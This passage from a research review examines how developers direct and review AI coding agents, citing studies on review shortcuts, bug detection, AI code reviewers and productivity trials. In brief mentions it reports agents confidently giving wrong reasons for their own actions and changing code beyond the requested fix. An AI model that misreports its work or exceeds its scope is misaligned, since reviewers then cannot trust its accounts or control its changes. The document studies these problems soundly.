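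When a developer asked for a repair after the run, the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing the fault, so the developer had to review everything again. If a change takes 20 minutes to read and needs three rounds of repairs, the reading takes 80 minutes in total. People looked for shortcuts, and the researchers describe four.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and paid less attention to the code if they liked the plan. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent followed the plan and that the plan was right.

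Another was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer said he could treat the code as a black box if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. That is a demanding condition, since many programs in *SpecBench* passed their visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

Developers also skimmed, looking at function names, summaries of the changes, diagrams or the agent's explanation and assuming that anything seriously wrong would stand out. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function. But the agent's explanation is a poor substitute for the code. One developer estimated that about 10% of the time, agents gave the wrong reason for what they had done, while sounding very confident.

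Finally, they trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but in Mehta's experiment different models, run repeatedly, misread the same bug report in the same way.

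The two researchers who analysed the interviews disagreed at first about whether these shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping, and settled on calling them "imperfect-yet-necessary". The interviews describe how people review code but don't measure how many bugs they miss as a result. The shortcuts may be riskier with today's longer runs than with the small tasks of mid-2025.

### More code than people can read

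Review capacity has become a serious problem since then. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by the publication LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the results. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger.

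These increases multiply. If a developer opens 25% more pull requests and each is 25% longer, reviewers have 56% more code to read. The survey gives no figure for how much longer the pull requests were, but 38% of respondents said review had slowed down, and 25% said it had sped up.

In a survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as human-written code, and 58% said they understood its purpose but not every detail. Just 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far a change's effects might spread.

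Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 pull requests by agents that public projects merged in May and June 2026, leaving out the smallest personal projects. For 44.3% of them, no person other than the author had reviewed the change on GitHub. Another person had reviewed only a third of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 87.5% of Cursor's. This doesn't necessarily contradict the LeadDev survey, because the person running the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, though nobody else would then have checked whether that person understood the job.

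Reviewers who see a lot of agents' work also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents on public projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval rates for pull requests written by humans fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change.

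The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, because people who began to approve more also tended to comment less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved, and all four of the main agents received updates in 2025. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. The researchers had no measure of defects in the code, so they can't rule out that the reviewers were right to relax.

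Some other evidence suggests that the agent code people merge isn't unusually buggy. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares merged pull requests by agents and humans, and mostly finds no significant difference in how often they introduced bugs that someone later had to fix. However, *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) finds that agents' merged bug fixes often leave the code harder to maintain, and warns that quick acceptance is an unreliable sign of quality.

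### What reviewers miss

Researchers can measure how many bugs people catch only if they know where the bugs are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each build six small features with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement, such as treating approved, refunded and cancelled charges differently in a billing task. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

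The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with results. They didn't seem to know when they had missed one. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Programming skill was a better predictor of who fixed the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Under the rule for permission prompts, this gap can determine whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose one change in ten has a silent defect that would cost $500, and a ten-minute review costs $17. Before subtracting that $17, the review saves an average of about $8 with a beginner,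 $20 with an intermediate programmer and $29 with an advanced one. A team that assigns reviews to its least experienced programmers to save money may not save any. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates could easily be different.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are very small. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, fixing 51% of silent defects compared with 28% in the first. By then they had seen how their earlier solutions did, but they had also had more practice. Telling reviewers which bugs they missed is probably worth trying, since few teams seem to do it. Only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations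 tracked defects that reached production.

Reviewing tests instead of code may not be much easier. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were equally confident about both.

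One faulty assertion checked a function that finds the items two lists have in common, without repeats. It looked reasonable, but it rejected the right answer whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Written explanations didn't help people overall, and poor ones made them more confident and less accurate. A developer who reviews an agent's tests and ignores its code could therefore approve faulty tests. The assertions came from old models. Current models may make fewer mistakes, but subtle ones would be no easier to spot.

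Labeling code as AI-written doesn't seem to be enough either. In the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers looked longer at labeled code but didn't review it more thoroughly. Thorough reading does appear to help. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, only 25% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and careful readers less often reported accepting code that later turned out to be buggy. But both answers were self-reported, and people who think of themselves as careful may remember fewer mistakes.

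### Agents reviewing agents

In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote, though 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That verification can catch false alarms but not bugs the tool missed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. In February, the best figure for Anthropic's models was 47.7%. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

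The researchers chose half the bugs from ones that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and half from ones that people discovered afterwards, so the study's 50% figure for reviewers doesn't measure their ability. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that reviewers had missed, but missed 20.4% of the ones they had caught. Together, people and the agent found 82.1%.

So the agent alone missed 28.1% of the bugs, and human reviewers had caught more than a third of those. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the first depends on the researchers' half-and-half mix of bugs. But they suggest that people add much more by reviewing code after an agent has than by approving commands after a classifier has checked them. People were also better than agents at noticing hard-to-maintain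 code, but worse at finding the most severe bugs.

Agents did worse on large changes and on 800 more tasks from a company's private code, where the detection rate fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The spreadsheet bug isn't visible in the change either, because nothing in the invoice fix shows what the accounts department's import expects.

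Review agents did worse in other tests. The strongest agents in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different bugs and models, so a team can't assume either figure applies to its own code.

False alarms are another problem. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers that had to explain their verdict and propose a fix accepted only 0.8% of buggy benchmark programs but rejected 16% of correct ones. If ten programs in 100 have a bug, such a reviewer will reject all or nearly all of those ten, along with about 14 correct ones. More than half its rejections will then be wrong, and someone has to identify which. Developers may already be doing this by ignoring much of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that projects adopted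 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggested code, significantly less than they adopted from human reviewers.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that teams should stop relying on human reviewers because they can't keep up and provide "no genuine assurance" when they do. The first claim is well supported, but the second is overstated. Participants in the Python experiment missed most of the silent defects but still caught 39% of them, and in the study by Yang and colleagues, dropping the human reviewers would have let through about one in ten of the known bugs.

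A more sensible response is to have people review the changes where their review is worth most. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for human review, a person reviews that engineer's work until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that part of the system. For the shop's date function, that engineer might be the only person who remembers the monthly import.

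## Whether human direction improves the result

Human direction should improve software whenever the person knows something useful that the agent doesn't. For example, an engineer who remembers that a monthly spreadsheet import relies on a shared function could tell the agent before it changes that function, or might catch the resulting date bug in review. Direction also takes time, and sometimes the agent would have done just as well alone. To measure the benefit, researchers need to compare similar jobs with more and less direction, but most of the data come from people who chose how much direction to give.

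### Expertise and success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which Osmani cites, has the largest dataset, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made most of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished), and Claude made most of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In the invoice example, deciding whether the accounts export should also change is planning, and deciding where to put the new code is execution.

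The model also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

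Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. A session counts as verified if the model judges that the person did what they set out to do and finds hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code changes. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the higher groups in 91% to 92%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to provide most of the benefit.

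Anthropic compared only sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else. The gap between experts and novices therefore can't arise simply because novices attempt different kinds of work. But experts may still choose better-defined tasks within each group, or work on tidier codebases.

A bigger problem is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. If a session goes badly and Claude has to correct the user's assumptions, the user looks less expert. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert and also creates the evidence that verified success requires. If novices and experts both got what they wanted in 60% of sessions, but a quarter of the novices' successes left hard evidence and half of the experts' did, their verified success rates would be 15% and 30%. Partial success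 doesn't require hard evidence, so the gap on that measure is more convincing, but it still depends on a model's reading of the conversation. Anthropic had no way to check whether people later used the code.

Experts got more work from each instruction than novices did, so expertise isn't the same as close steering. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions by Claude, and a novice's set off five. Much of that difference comes from the work they were doing. With the type and value of the work, the model and several other factors held constant, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions, or about 41% over four steps, compared with a raw difference of 140%. The study doesn't support the idea that people succeed by instructing an agent more often.

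*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) finds a similar association in public projects. Core developers review agents' work in more depth, for example by suggesting alternative solutions, and more of their agents' pull requests get merged. Peripheral contributors tend to merge changes even when the checks are incomplete. But core developers mainly give agents documentation and tests, which are probably easier to get merged, and they may have more influence over what the project accepts.

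### Whether agents have unused autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In a typical session of about four turns, the chance of at least one interruption would rise from 19% to 31% if interruptions were independent.

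Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may come from people discovering a setting they prefer. People who disliked working with agents may also have left before their 750th session. Only some interruptions are corrections. In a large sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

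The study's most ambitious claim is that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were learning to use abilities the models already had. They may also have been choosing jobs better suited to long runs. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

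The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but this may reflect the size of the tasks rather than a lack of trust. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed usually gave agents small, well-defined pieces of production work, which an agent may finish quickly even if the developer would have let it work longer.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But better models would produce both changes, so the earlier interventions may well have been necessary at the time.

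Anthropic also points to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, though it warns that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. That horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and most developers want a higher one. In Ord's constant-risk model, an agent with a five-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person up to just over four minutes. A developer who needs that reliability has a good reason to keep runs short.

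Models have improved a lot since then, but Hong found in November that even the strongest public models fell short of an employee's standard on real work. The overhang is most believable for routine actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface are irreversible, and in its later experiment, a classifier caught dangerous commands much more often than people did. None of this shows that agents could make most of the planning decisions. Testing this would require giving the same model the same jobs and randomly varying which decisions people make.

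### Experiments on delegation

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed 19 Microsoft employees in early 2025 as they used the coding agent Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in public projects they had worked on before. Developers succeeded on 38% of issues when they gave the agent the whole issue at once, and on 83% when they divided the issue into parts and asked for the next part only once they were satisfied with the last.

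Working step by step took an average of 11 prompts per issue, compared with seven for one-shot work. But it succeeded more often, and dividing by the success rates gives about 13 prompts per solved issue, compared with about 18 for one-shot work.

Developers also solved 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent expert knowledge of the project, but only 2 of the 7 where they didn't. They solved 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some of the code by hand, compared with 5 of the 15 where they wrote none. Debugging and testing by hand made no clear difference.

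However, the developers chose their own approach. One said he trusted the agent with contained issues but had to point it in the right direction when an issue involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, the step-by-step group had harder issues, and working step by step helped more than it appears. But developers who can divide an issue into sensible parts probably understand it better, which would help them however they used the agent. Success may also partly explain why developers wrote code by hand, since they may finish a fix themselves only when it is nearly right.

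A better model could reverse the comparison. Suppose a one-shot attempt takes a minutes of a developer's attention and succeeds with probability p, while a step-by-step attempt takes b minutes and succeeds with probability q. If the developer starts again after each failure, working step by step takes less attention when

b/a < q/p

In the Microsoft study, step-by-step work took 1.6 times as many prompts per attempt as the one-shot approach but succeeded 2.2 times as often. Using prompts as a rough measure of attention, step-by-step work therefore took less attention per success. If a newer model succeeded on 75% of one-shot attempts and 90% of step-by-step ones, step-by-step work would succeed only 1.2 times as often. With the same number of prompts as before, the one-shot approach would then take less attention per success, even though it fails more often. This calculation assumes that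 the developer notices every failure and that a fresh attempt has the same chance of success. Both assumptions favour the one-shot approach.

A controlled experiment from the same period points the other way, but it compared tools rather than styles of delegation. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students used both GitHub Copilot, which suggested code for them to use and run, and the agent OpenHands, in random order. They solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of the students' time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands.

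More human involvement therefore doesn't necessarily produce better results. But the agent could also do things that this version of Copilot couldn't, such as run commands and set up the software a project needs, and one participant spent about eight minutes on that setup with Copilot. Because the researchers deliberately chose problems that existing agents hadn't solved, the 60% suggests that people added something, but it's impossible to tell how much without a group of agents trying the same tasks alone.

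The clearest causal evidence that direction helps comes from the experiments with simulated clients, in which researchers controlled whether the agent could get the missing requirements. Success rose sharply when it could. This strongly supports giving an agent information it lacks, but not watching it work.

Evidence on correcting an agent's work is more mixed. In the Microsoft study, developers used 52% of their prompts for code changes to ask the agent to refine an earlier change, and they solved only 30% of the issues where they requested no refinements. That model's first attempts were evidently often not good enough. Yet some participants thought continued correction could take the agent further in the wrong direction, and one recommended going back to an earlier point or explaining the task in more detail.

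### Planning and the work that follows

A developer can also avoid some corrections by putting more effort into the plan. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, describe how planning affects the rest of the work. They start from a model of supervision that Thomas Sheridan developed for machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, a supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. For coding agents, the researchers replace these five stages with seven:

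| Stage | What the developer does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and criteria for success | Asks for German dates and rules out changes to the accounts export |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Sees the agent open the shared function |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | Starts another agent on a different bug |
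| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Checks an invoice and tries the import |
| Teach | Sends the agent corrections | Tells it to restore the export's old date order |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code personally | Changes the line by hand |
| Update Assets | Records a lesson for later runs | Adds the import to the instruction file |

The biggest change is that planning now includes the initial teaching, because an agent can act directly on a plan written in ordinary language. Reviewing is now separate from monitoring, since developers often look away until the agent has finished. After making corrections, the developer monitors or waits again, then does another review. If a developer spots a fundamental problem during the run, they stop the agent and return to the plan.

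Park and colleagues built the framework by watching 19 experienced developers each work on their own task for about 40 minutes, then asking them to draw how they usually work. The researchers had just shown them Sheridan's model, so the drawings were likely to resemble it somewhat. The researchers then studied 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. In the first 30 discussions they analysed, 33% of the relevant excerpts concerned review, 18% planning and 7% monitoring. These percentages measure what people discussed, not how they spent their time. The sample also favours people who supervise a lot, because the researchers chose the discussions with the most passages about supervision.

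Many of these developers plan together with the agent. Some have it interview them until it has no more questions, and others ask two models for rival plans and have each criticise the other's. They state the goal and what the agent must not do, and sometimes name the files it may change. One reported that with a tight enough plan, the agent could do the whole job in a single pass. Others said good plans let them leave agents alone for days.

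These are personal reports, and nobody compared the same jobs with weaker plans. But Claude Code users send back a large share of plans, so they often find something to change before any code exists. Whether extra planning saves time depends on how many later corrections it prevents. Suppose each round of correction and review takes 15 minutes. Ten minutes of extra planning saves 20 minutes overall if it reduces three rounds to one, but wastes 10 minutes if the job would have needed only one round without it. Extra planning is most likely to save time when several parts of the code depend on the same decision.

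More correction can also cause problems. One developer in the discussions described "scope drift over long sessions", in which successive fixes lead the agent to build on its own earlier assumptions. A long series of small corrections may therefore be a sign that the plan needs rewriting.

### What direction costs in time

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known measurement of how AI affects developers' speed. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in mature open-source projects they already knew, using AI for some and not for others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

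*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists possible reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its work. They also worked interactively with an agent that had limited abilities, rather than leaving it to work alone. The trial therefore included the time spent on close direction, but it compared working with AI to working without it, so it can't show whether less direction would have been faster.

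METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time. If the tasks they held back were more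 like these, the true benefit was probably larger.

Some developers also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while the agent ran. How long a task takes can be very different from how much attention it needs. When Chen and colleagues included the agent's own working time, correct solutions took an average of 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot, but needed only half as much of the person's time. Steering takes much more of a developer's time if they watch the agent for the other 15 minutes than if they can do something else.

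In another study from February, METR (2026) tried to measure attention directly, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It counted every ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message, and used a model to estimate how long the successful work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

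METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, because people use agents for some jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done, and the model usually overestimated how long the work would have taken by hand. The method also leaves out any ten-minute period in which a developer reads code without typing, so it could miss much of the time spent on careful review, but it counts a full ten minutes for a single short message.

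Survey respondents also report large speedups. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents' median estimate of their speedup from AI tools was three times, but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to two times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how inaccurate the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In this November pilot, METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. The better model made human time more productive, but the comparison doesn't show how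 much of that time was necessary. The same design could test this if METR varied the number of human hours instead of the model.

Measurements of a single developer's time also leave out other people's work. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that developers with AI write much more code without releasing a matching amount of new software. These figures don't separate well-directed agents from poorly directed ones, but they mean that a developer who skips ten minutes of planning may look faster even if a colleague then spends an extra half hour on the review.
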